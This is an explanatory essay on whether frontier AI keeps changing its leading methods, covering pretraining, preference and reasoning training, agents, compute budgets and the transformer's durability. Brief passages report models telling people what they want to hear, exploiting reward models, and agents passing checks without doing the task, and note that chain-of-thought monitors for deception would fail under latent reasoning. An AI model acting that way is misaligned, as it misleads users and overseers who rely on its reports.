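# Whether frontier AI keeps changing its leading methods

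## What counts as a change of paradigm

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The companies that build these models have changed their methods several times within a few years. They first relied on making models bigger, then added training on people's preferences, and later trained models to reason at length and to carry out long tasks with software tools. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) traces this progression from ChatGPT in 2022 to the agents of mid-2026. Some researchers see these changes as separate paradigms. Others see them as additions to one method, and still others expect that something different will have to replace that method.

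Part of that disagreement is about evidence, but a good part comes from the word "paradigm", which writers apply to anything from the basic mathematics of learning to how a finished model uses computing time to answer a question. Telling these meanings apart takes some knowledge of how developers make a frontier model.

### From a blank network to a working agent

Modern AI is based on deep learning, which trains neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units, and each connection between units has a strength called a weight. Developers run examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error, so the network learns patterns without a programmer having to write them as rules. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, most leading models use an arrangement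 of units called the transformer, which dates from 2017. Its distinctive part is attention, which calculates how much each of the other words matters to the word being processed. In "the cup fell off the table and it broke", a trained transformer can treat "cup" as much more relevant than "table" when it processes "it".

In pretraining, the next step, developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the transformer to predict each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The average penalty falls predictably as developers use more computing, C, for training. It roughly follows a scaling law, a × C⁻ᵇ, where researchers fit a and b to experiments.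 If b is 0.05, ten times the computing lowers the penalty by only about 11 percent.

The leading companies publish little about their training, so an open model shows the stages more clearly. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The team pretrained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. In the next stage, which developers call mid-training, the team continued the same prediction task on about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully, and mixed in records of agents at work.

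Pretraining yields a base model, which does little but continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush, followed by the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator, and scraps of what looks like a calendar page. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, added his dates in office, and stopped.

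Post-training covers all the training that follows pretraining. Lambert divides it into three kinds. The simplest is instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good responses, still one token at a time. OpenAI used it, with demonstrations written by labellers, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper behind its InstructGPT model. OpenAI's reason was that making a model bigger does not by itself make it better at doing what its user wants.

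In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same request. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings, then use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards whole responses that score well. For example, a curt reply and a kind one may give the same sound advice to a user who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation, and RLHF can teach the model which of the two raters prefer.

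Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with a program that checks, for example, whether a maths answer matches the known result or a piece of code passes its tests. The K2 team trained five specialist versions of its largest model this way, in fields such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning, with a verifier scoring the outcome of each attempt. It then merged their weights into a single model and fine-tuned that model on another round of demonstrations. The reinforcement learning took 4.7 days and the final fine-tuning took 8.6 days.

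Pretraining still used most of the computing in that project. But *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), says that over the past year mid- and post-training have started to match and overtake general pretraining as the most expensive stages. Outsiders can hardly check this for closed models.

After post-training, developers freeze the model's weights and deploy it. How well it answers a question still depends on test-time compute, the computing it uses on that question. The usual way to use more is a chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate steps before its answer and each step becomes input for the next. The *International AI Safety Report* includes a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it and sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning steps answered "sugar cube", while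 a model with them considered pencil, coffee beans and candle, compared how well each fitted the lines, and chose the coffee bean.

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to use long chains of thought. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, counts as the first. By 2026 even fairly small open models had a "thinking" mode, including Google's Gemma 4 family, which ranges from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*). A model can also use latent reasoning, keeping its intermediate steps in its internal numbers instead of writing them out as readable text.

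Developers also connect models to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, using additional software called scaffolding. The result is an agent. If a user asks for the cheapest train to Lyon on Friday, the agent searches the web, processes the results, compares prices and may search again. None of this changes the model's weights. A system that retained what it learned from such experience after deployment would have continual learning, which models with frozen weights lack.

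### Four levels, four rates of change

These ingredients belong to different levels, and a method can change at one level while the others stay the same. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander lists the landmarks in the development of today's language models, with dates. The table sorts the later landmarks by level.

| Level | What it settles | Current form | Landmark |
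|---|---|---|---|
| Learning principle | How a system acquires abilities at all | Deep learning | 2010 |
| Architecture | How information moves through the network | Transformer | 2017 |
| Training recipe | Which data and rewards, in which order | Pretraining, instruction tuning, RLHF, RLVR | 2022 (RLHF) |
| Use of computing at run time | How much work goes into an answer, and of what kind | Chain of thought, tools | 2024 |

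The learning principle is sixteen years old in its modern form, and its roots go back to the neural networks of the 1950s. The architecture is nine years old. Recipes and run-time methods are much younger. Alexander leaves out RLVR, which would move the recipe's date to 2024 as well. The claim that AI overturns its methods every two years and the claim that nothing basic has changed since 2017 can therefore both be right if they refer to different levels.

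Alexander compares his list to an evolutionary tree. Today's chatbots share a recent common ancestor with one another and only a very remote one with everything else that descends from the early networks. On this picture, a call for "a new paradigm" is vague unless the caller specifies how far back the new branch has to start.

More than one level can change at once. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that the main innovation of reasoning models is their training, which makes it a change of recipe. But the training also produces a model that calculates at length when in use, which matters separately. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to output one token, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out. Writing the steps down and processing them again loosens this limit. Kempt and Lavie cite a 2024 result by Merrill and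 Sabharwal that transformers with a chain of thought can solve a strictly larger class of problems than transformers that answer in a single step, even though the architecture is the same.

### Where writers draw the line

Writers often use "paradigm shift" for changes at different levels. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) lists three paradigm shifts in machine translation: from statistical models to recurrent neural networks (which process a sentence word by word), from those to transformers, and from transformers to large language models. The first is a change of learning principle, the second of architecture, and the third of recipe and scale, since those large language models are themselves transformers. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) applies the term to a change of recipe alone, the move from training on collections of text to training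 on records of actions in a workspace with files, browsers and terminals.

Genewein and colleagues use the term more carefully. They first describe the current paradigm, in which developers pretrain large transformers on human-made data, fine-tune them in stages, freeze the weights, and improve performance at run time with chains of thought, retrieval and tools. They call continual learning an "evolution" of this paradigm, along with near-unlimited context (the amount of material a model can take into account at once) and training for decisions in interactive environments. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as "completely novel architectures or optimization procedures". Their candidates include spiking neurons on brain-like chips, analog computing and pretraining by reinforcement learning. By this definition, test-time compute is part of the current paradigm.

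The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs benchmarks and competitions for machine reasoning, uses "paradigm" differently. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls the scaling of pretraining the dominant paradigm of 2019 to 2024, describes test-time compute as "a second scaling paradigm", and also refers to a paradigm of large reasoning models. This usage rests on results from ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's 2019 puzzle set, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Base models did badly on it however much their makers scaled them up, and those of March 2026 still did. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at run time, were the first language-model systems to make substantial progress on it.

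ARC Prize counts the arrival of o1 as a change of paradigm and Genewein and colleagues do not, though they agree on what happened. ARC Prize judges a change by what it newly enables systems to do, while Genewein and colleagues judge it by how much of the existing way of building systems it discards.

Neither criterion is sharp. Genewein and colleagues identify evolutions partly by the large research community already working on them, so a topic can stop being a shift simply by becoming popular. Their division between evolutions and shifts also doesn't match the levels. They discuss Mamba, an architecture without the transformer's attention, as a way the present paradigm may evolve, but they list pretraining by reinforcement learning, a change of recipe, among the possible shifts.

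ARC Prize's criterion depends on its puzzles, but the foundation believes that frontier reasoning models have trained, by accident or by design, on many similar tasks. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention it. To the extent that this contamination explains the later scores, the gain comes from the training recipe rather than from computation at run time.

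The word "paradigm" has an older and stricter meaning, made famous by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used it for the model achievements, problems and standards that a scientific community shares. He argued that a new paradigm takes over when the old one cannot account for a growing number of failures, and that the change alters even which questions seem worth asking. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) stays close to this meaning, reserving the term for conceptual reorderings such as Newton's laws and plate tectonics. Genewein and colleagues share part of Kuhn's view, since they expect a shift mainly once the present approach has reached its limits.

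ARC Prize's two scaling paradigms fit Kuhn's pattern poorly. The foundation points out that reasoning models work well only where the base model already covers the subject, so test-time compute builds on pretraining rather than displacing it. Similarly, Lambert says post-training still uses RLHF, now as one part of a recipe that includes newer methods. "Paradigm churn" is an unsettled term for the repeated replacement of the leading method by a different one within a few years. A quick succession of additions doesn't meet that definition, however much each one improves the models.

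### The positions and the stakes

People who think the leading methods keep changing look mainly at recipes and run-time computing, while those who think one method has stayed and gained additions look at the learning principle and the architecture. The second group can point out that the K2 team still used the transformer in November 2026.

Others think the replacement is still to come, but they differ over how deep it must go. In Alexander's account, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun expects that deep learning may be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, but that large language models will not be, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine insights from deep learning with something else. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's combination falls short of AGI. Because they class several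 missing ingredients as evolutions, a reader could cite them in support of either of the last two positions.

Forecasts of AI progress depend on whether the leading methods keep changing. Many forecasts extend a trend in a measure such as the time horizon, from the research organisation METR, or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the institute Epoch AI. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. A trend might survive a change of method if it comes from growing computing power, but it might not if it comes from a few lucky inventions. To separate the two, researchers estimate a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing power the old method would need to match the new one.

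For safety work and regulation, the level of the change matters more than its size. A monitor that scans chains of thought for signs of deception is useful as long as models write out their reasoning. If models switched to latent reasoning, the monitor would have nothing to scan, even if the rest of the method stayed the same. Some laws single out powerful models by the amount of computing used to train them. Such thresholds don't account for what a developer adds later by letting the same model run for longer.

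## The case that the leading methods keep changing

People who expect AI's leading methods to keep changing can point to a record much longer than that of language models. In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (2019), Karen Hao, then a reporter at MIT Technology Review, tried to measure those changes. She took the abstract of every paper in the "artificial intelligence" section of arXiv, a free online archive, up to 18 November 2018, and counted how often particular words appeared each year.

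The largest shift Hao found was the decline of knowledge-based systems, which apply rules written by people, in favour of machine learning. The use of words such as "logic", "constraint" and "rule" fell the most, while the use of "data", "network" and "performance" rose the most. Hao's explanation is that in the 1980s, people working on ambitious projects to write down common sense discovered that a program needed far too many rules before it could do anything useful. Machine learning programs extract their rules from data instead.

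Neural networks then overtook the other kinds of machine learning. Through the 1990s and 2000s they had competed with Bayesian networks (which calculate with probabilities), support vector machines (which look for the boundary that best separates two classes of examples) and evolutionary algorithms. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto entered a deep network in ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest, and won by more than ten percentage points. Hao's last trend was a rapid rise in mentions of reinforcement learning. She traces it to October 2015, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a professional player at Go. (Her article calls him the world champion, but he was the European champion, Fan Hui.)

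Hao concludes that essentially every decade has had a different dominant technique: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told her that the 2020s should be no different. If he is right, the era of deep learning might soon end.

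Hao's data support only part of the list. As she points out, the archive's AI section goes back only to 1993 and holds a fraction of the field's work, so the entries up to the 1980s rest on general history rather than her count. For the 1990s and 2000s, she describes "steady competition" between several methods, which is hard to reconcile with one method dominating each decade. A word count also measures what researchers were interested in, which is not quite the same as what worked best.

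Domingos's forecast has not yet come true. With three years of the decade left, deep learning still underlies the frontier models and dominates the field far more than it did in 2019. Hao's observation about reinforcement learning has held up better. In 2018 its best-known successes were in games. Developers have since made it a standard part of training language models, and a few now report using more computing for the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, than for pretraining.

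The strongest current version of this view is therefore that the training recipe keeps changing, rather than the learning principle. Developers have changed what they mainly try to scale up about four times since 2019, which is faster than Hao's rate of one change per decade.

### Scaled pretraining

In 2019, developers usually pretrained a language model and then fine-tuned it separately for each task, often on thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's GPT-3, from May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 a year earlier. Its users could instead describe a task in the prompt and add a few worked examples, and the model would continue the pattern without any change to its weights. Given a few examples, a version with 13 billion parameters added two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time. The full-sized model, trained on the same kind of text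 with the same objective, almost never failed.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published the reasoning behind this bet in January 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and found that prediction error fell as a power law in computing, with an exponent of about 0.05. Each increase in computing reduced the error only slightly, but the pattern held over many orders of magnitude, so a developer could estimate the result of a very expensive run from cheap ones. They also found that details of the network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference within wide limits, which was discouraging for anyone hoping to make progress with a cleverer design.

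The rule for dividing computing between model size and training data changed a little over two years later. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters but outperformed the company's 280-billion-parameter Gopher with about the same training compute, because DeepMind trained Chinchilla on far more text. Genewein and colleagues cite Chinchilla as evidence that developers have to increase data along with model size.

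### Training on preferences

InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, changed how people thought about model size. OpenAI's raters preferred responses from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time, and about 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

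The mechanism depends on the reward model, which scores both responses in each pair, r₁ for the one people preferred and r₂ for the other. Its training penalty is −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a probability. If the preferred response scores two points higher, the penalty is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the penalty is about 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce this penalty. When OpenAI then trained the language model against these scores, it deducted points if the model drifted too far from its starting version.

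About 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and rankings, and most of the test requests came from OpenAI's own customers. The result therefore reflects which responses people prefer and doesn't show that the small model knew as much as the large one. But it put the value of another round of scaling in doubt for a company with a product to sell, because the extra training for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of the computing OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

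### Training to reason

Developers can take preference training only so far, because the reward model is an imperfect copy of the raters' judgement. A language model that trains against it for long enough finds responses that score well but aren't good. Training with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a rule, such as one that checks whether the answer is 204. A wrong answer can't pass that check by sounding convincing, so developers can train against the rule for much longer. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods as adjusting the model's weights to maximise E[r(o)], the average reward r for an output o, and differing only in where r comes from.

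OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024 and reported that, with one attempt per problem, it solved 74 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad team. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had solved about 12 percent. The company did not disclose the training method, but it published two curves showing that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question.

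In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described an experiment called R1-Zero, in which its researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base version of their model DeepSeek-V3, without first showing it demonstrations of reasoning. They rewarded the model for accurate answers, which a program checked, and for putting its reasoning between a pair of markers. They avoided neural reward models for these tasks because they expected the language model to exploit them. During training, R1-Zero's score on the same AIME rose from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent, its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to go back and check its steps.

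R1-Zero was also hard to read and switched languages mid-argument. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on a few thousand readable chains of thought, then added a reward for keeping to one language, and finally ran further rounds of training for general use. R1 scored 79.8 percent, against 79.2 percent for the then-current version of o1. The survey *LLMs4All* (2025) lists R1 at the same size as V3, 671 billion parameters with 37 billion active for each token, so the gain came from training an existing kind of network differently.

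The algorithm behind R1, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is fairly simple. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the version DeepSeek used later that year. The model makes a group of attempts at the same question, a reward function scores each one, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. Suppose a right answer to a maths problem earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets two of eight attempts right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, within limits on how far a single update can go. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every attempt gets 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

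Reinforcement learning trains a model in a different way from pretraining, which is one of the better arguments for regarding it as a change of method and not just another dataset. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) explains that in pretraining and instruction tuning, the model approximates a fixed collection of text that somebody else produced, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from its own output. Pretraining and instruction tuning are therefore limited by the text, while reinforcement learning depends on the model sometimes succeeding and on there being a way to recognise when it does.

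### Training on long tasks

In 2025 and 2026 developers extended this to agents, which may take many steps before a program checks the result. For each kind of task, developers need an environment, which is a simulated workspace with tools, a goal and a way to score the outcome.

For V3.2, DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts. It used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in six fields, including agentic coding and agentic search, and used them to produce training data for one general model. DeepSeek then trained that model further on a mix of reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage. Earlier recipes had trained these one after another, and DeepSeek found that merging them helped avoid the usual problem of a model losing one skill as it learns the next.

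Long tasks make the learning signal much sparser. DeepSeek's formula gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so in a successful attempt, a pointless detour counts as much as a decisive correction to a program. Training also becomes unstable. To save time, developers generate many attempts at once, then update the model several times on that batch, so the later updates train it on attempts by an older version of itself. DeepSeek's remedy includes discarding failed attempts that the current model has become much less likely to make.

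No single score was as important to the case for this stage as the AIME was to the case for reasoning. The argument came more from companies comparing themselves with their rivals. DeepSeek blamed the growing gap between open models and the best closed ones partly on too little computing in post-training. It reported that V3.2 performed comparably to GPT-5, and that a variant with more computing, trained only on reasoning, reached gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, built its second coding model from the same pretrained model as its first, but scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold.

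### Where the computing went

If the leading method is the one on which developers spend their next dollar, their budgets should show when the lead changed, but few companies publish them. The most useful published counterexample comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that documents its training in unusual detail. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that pretraining still took most of the institute's computing, though post-training lasted about nine days. The table compares this with what other developers have disclosed.

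| Model | Date | Later training compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, largest version | 2022 | Less than 2% of GPT-3's pretraining | Operations |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 5% of the cost of its base model | Dollars |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | More than 10% of pretraining | Cost |
| Olmo 3 | December 2025 | Less than pretraining | GPU hours |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | More than the pretraining of its base model | Computing |
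| Composer 2.5 | 2026 | 85% of the total | Computing |

The figure for R1 is the $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported for R1's own training, divided by the roughly $5.6 million it reported for V3. The figure for Composer 2.5 comes from Cursor, which describes the 85 percent as "additional training and RL". That probably includes some ordinary next-token prediction, since Cursor pretrained its previous model, which used the same base, further on code before starting reinforcement learning.

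Cursor's numbers are the most striking but also the least representative. Cursor built Composer 2 and 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot had already paid for the pretraining, so Cursor would naturally spend its own money on the later stages. Composer 1.5 is even harder to judge, because outsiders can't work out how much computing "more than its pretraining" amounts to without knowing the base model. When Cursor released the first Composer in October 2025, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the announcement didn't mention a base model, and a Cursor researcher avoided the question when people asked.

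Reinforcement learning's share of training also depends on whether it is measured in money or in operations. When Epoch AI estimates training costs, it assumes that pretraining uses 15 to 35 percent of a chip's theoretical speed and reinforcement learning only 5 to 20 percent, because the model spends so much of the time generating attempts. At the midpoints of those ranges, an hour of reinforcement learning performs half as many operations as an hour of pretraining. If a developer split its chip hours equally between the two, reinforcement learning would account for half the money but only a third of the operations.

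The evidence for the largest closed models is indirect. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a late 2025 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports Epoch's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining computing than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models had each been about a hundred times larger than the last. GPT-4.5 disappointed on its release in February 2025, and Epoch analyst Josh You believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. SemiAnalysis goes further and claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so post-training alone drove 18 months of gains. OpenAI has not published the information that would confirm this.

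Genewein and colleagues also state that mid- and post-training have begun to match and overtake pretraining. They added this statement to their June report when they revised it in November 2026. They give no figures, but they work at Google DeepMind, so they are better placed than most to know. The late date also fits the table, where the share was still small in most 2025 disclosures.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that a bigger budget should favour reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits scaling laws to both stages to find the best way to divide a fixed budget between them. Further pretraining is the better use of a small budget, but reinforcement learning should receive a larger share as the total grows. Some of the models behind this result have only 20 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model,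 so it may not hold at the frontier, though it is consistent with the direction developers have been taking.

### Added, or replaced?

A sceptic can accept this history and still deny that any method was replaced. R1 began as a pretrained model, and V3.2 was still trained on human preferences, in the same stage as its agent tasks. Better pretraining also makes the later stages work better. Sasha Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, writes that Cursor got better results from reinforcement learning when it first lowered the model's pretraining loss. If each new method needs the old ones, it doesn't seem to have replaced them.

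The best reply to the argument for continuity is that developers' work has changed, even though the ingredients have carried over. Each method depended on a different scarce resource. Scaled pretraining needed chips and text, and preference training needed people who could judge responses consistently. Reasoning training needs questions with checkable answers, and developers have to keep finding harder ones as the model improves, because it learns nothing from questions it always or never solves. For agents, the scarce resource is environments to train in. Cursor reported having to run hundreds of thousands of simulated coding workspaces at once. Dylan Patel and AJ Kourabi of SemiAnalysis wrote in June 2025 that the infrastructure for reinforcement learning differs considerably from that for pretraining.

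A change in what is scarce can also change who can compete. About four months after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek matched its score on a prominent mathematics exam. Cursor entered the market for coding models without pretraining a large model of its own. Neither would have been likely if success depended only on the scale of pretraining.

Measures of progress changed as well. Kaplan and his colleagues tracked the penalty for wrong predictions, which was of little use to OpenAI for judging whether customers would like the result, as the comparison between the small InstructGPT and the large GPT-3 showed. Win rates among raters are of little use for judging whether a proof is correct, and accuracy on exam questions doesn't measure whether an agent will finish a job that takes several hours. A forecaster who had followed only the leading measure of 2020 would have missed most of what made later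 models useful, though this doesn't establish how much each change contributed overall.

The models' typical faults changed too. A base model rambles, or continues a question with more questions. A model trained too heavily on preferences learns to tell people what they want to hear. R1-Zero reasoned well but mixed languages, which made its reasoning hard to follow, so DeepSeek now rewards consistent language. An agent may pass the test that checks its work without doing the task. Each fault needs its own remedy, and safety researchers in particular can't assume that a remedy for one will help with the next.

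This answer shows that developers' daily problems have changed several times, but it doesn't show that the methods themselves keep being replaced. If paradigm churn is defined as repeated replacement, the recipe changes qualify only when "leading method" means the one that developers are currently scaling up fastest, which is a looser sense of "leading" than the one in Hao's list.

Some experiments suggest that even the order of the training stages is temporary, which would support the case that the leading methods keep changing. Li and colleagues, at Tencent, applied reinforcement learning to ordinary text. The model reasons about a passage, predicts the next sentence, and gets a reward of 1 if a second model judges that the prediction means the same as the real sentence. With a 4-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, this raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science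 questions, from 31.3 to 39.4 percent. Genewein and colleagues list pretraining by reinforcement learning as a possible paradigm shift, but the Tencent team applied its method after normal pretraining, so its work is only a partial step toward that shift. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares the usual separate stages with a single procedure that combines mid-training and reinforcement learning. On logic puzzles, the combined procedure did better at small and large budgets, while staged training was competitive at medium ones. On puzzles harder than those in training, the combined procedure did better at almost every budget. Both experiments are small, and frontier developers have not shown that either approach works at their scale.

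Pretraining, which seemed to have lost its lead, may be regaining it. The article in the newsletter Transformer attributes the pause in pretraining to two temporary conditions. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and You estimates that the next large step in pretraining would have tied up around half of them for three months. Reasoning training also offered similar gains for much less money. Both conditions were fading in late 2025, as new data centres opened and post-training became expensive too. You did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations, the next step on the old trend, before 2027. Cursor has since announced that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing.

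In Hao's history, neural networks nearly died out before they came to dominate the field, which is a precedent for such a return. But researchers in the 2000s could build support vector machines without neural networks, whereas every leading reasoning model whose training is public started from a pretrained model.

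## The case that one method has stayed and been added to

The opposite view starts from that dependence on pretraining. Since OpenAI's first GPT in 2018, developers of leading language models have used the transformer, trained it to predict the next token, and adjusted its weights by gradient descent, which reduces the error in small steps. On this view, preference, reasoning and agent training build on a network that pretraining has already made capable.

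Pretraining is the more fundamental stage. Without its reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 would be DeepSeek-V3, which can still translate, summarise and write code. But reinforcement learning would have almost nothing to reinforce in a model that hadn't been pretrained. If a network with random weights chooses among 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a correct ten-token answer is about one in 10⁵⁰, so in practice it would never earn a reward to learn from. DeepMind's AlphaZero did learn chess and Go without human games, but a chess position usually offers only a few dozen legal moves, and every game ends in a result it could learn from.

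### A wager on the architecture

Two researchers have bet on how long the transformer will last. Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, bet that a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Sasha Rush, then at Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, bet against him. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market that copies the wager, lists the terms. The wager is still open.

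Rush explained his choice in an October 2022 interview with the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*). He was interested in S4, a state-space model that processes text in order and carries a running summary instead of looking back at every word. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and had come to the gloomy conclusion that the innovations had been in data, pretraining and various extensions, and that code written in 2017 was still roughly right.

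He nevertheless told Potts that he expected to lose. Very large training runs need years of planning, so the people in charge avoid risky changes, even if a better design exists. Chip makers then build hardware to suit the transformer, which makes alternatives even harder to try. Frankle gives the transformer itself more credit. According to an automatic summary of a podcast interview on TubeGraph, he recalled that countless papers proposed small changes to early transformers, but developers mostly kept the 2017 design. He thinks its inventors hit a "sweet spot".

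These explanations fit the same history but lead to different expectations. If the transformer has survived because it is good, a rival has to be better. If it has survived because switching is expensive, a rival may already exist, and a drop in the cost of trying it could be enough. (Rush himself now works at Cursor on coding models that start from a transformer.)

Forecasters have increasingly favoured Frankle's side of the wager. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) has the same date as the wager. Its probability of yes rose from 72 percent in October 2024 to 90 percent in February 2025 and 98 percent on 22 November 2025, the latest value available, though only 19 people had made a forecast. The probabilities on Manifold's copy of the wager were much lower, at 56 percent in August 2025 and 64 percent in April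 2026.

Wording probably accounts for some of that gap, along with thin trading. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* set a stricter test for change, resolving to no only if the best model differed from a transformer as much as a transformer differs from the recurrent networks before it. That market stood at 97 percent in December 2025. Its deadline was a year earlier, which also made a yes more likely, but traders seem to have had little doubt that something recognisable as a transformer would lead. They were less sure what "Transformer-like" would include, which is reasonable given the several changes to the architecture since 2017.

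### Mixture of experts

A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. In a mixture of experts, developers replace the feed-forward layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for every token. Only the experts with the highest scores run. If Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i for token x, and gᵢ is its weight from the router, the layer's output is the sum of gᵢEᵢ(x) over the chosen experts. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 have 256 experts and use eight per token, plus one that always runs. The model therefore uses only about 5.5 percent of its parameters for each token. This lets developers make a model much larger without greatly increasing the computation per token.

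Frontier developers have widely adopted this change. According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major open model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 is a mixture-of-experts transformer. The designs are often closely related. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* describes how Moonshot built Kimi K2 by scaling DeepSeek's architecture up to a trillion parameters. Among closed developers, Google has described Gemini 3 Pro as a mixture-of-experts transformer. OpenAI used the design in the open models it released in August 2025, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the architecture of its flagship models.

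Mixture of experts is hard to count as a replacement for the transformer, because it leaves attention unchanged. Even Rush seems to accept this. A Manifold trader who asked him reported that a mixture of experts counts as a transformer as long as the experts are transformers.

### Cheaper substitutes for attention

Attention is under more pressure. It compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes four times as many comparisons. The model also has to store a record of every token so far. Dubach estimates in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that a 70-billion-parameter model reading a million tokens needs about 320 gigabytes of memory for this record alone. People have been trying to avoid these demands for years. The pseudonymous writer Gwern catalogued attempts back when users were annoyed by GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens.

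Linear attention removes the growing store with a piece of algebra. In ordinary attention, each token has a key k, which is used for matching, and a value v, which is the information it passes on. The current token t has a query qₜ. The model averages the earlier values vᵢ, weighting each by exp(qₜ·kᵢ), so a close match between query and key counts for much more. If the designer drops the exponential and the averaging, the output is just the sum of (qₜ·kᵢ)vᵢ. That sum equals Sₜqₜ, where Sₜ is a matrix that the model can update one token at a time:

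Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

The matrix stays the same size however long the text becomes, so the total work grows only in proportion to the text's length. But a matrix of fixed size cannot keep every detail of an unlimited text. Newer versions use the space better by letting old contents fade and by clearing what is stored under a key before writing a new value there.

State-space models such as Mamba, a successor to S4, use a similar method derived from the mathematics of control systems. They keep a state h and update it by hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ, where xₜ is the current input. In Mamba, A and B vary with the input, so the model can learn to retain a name and gradually discard filler words.

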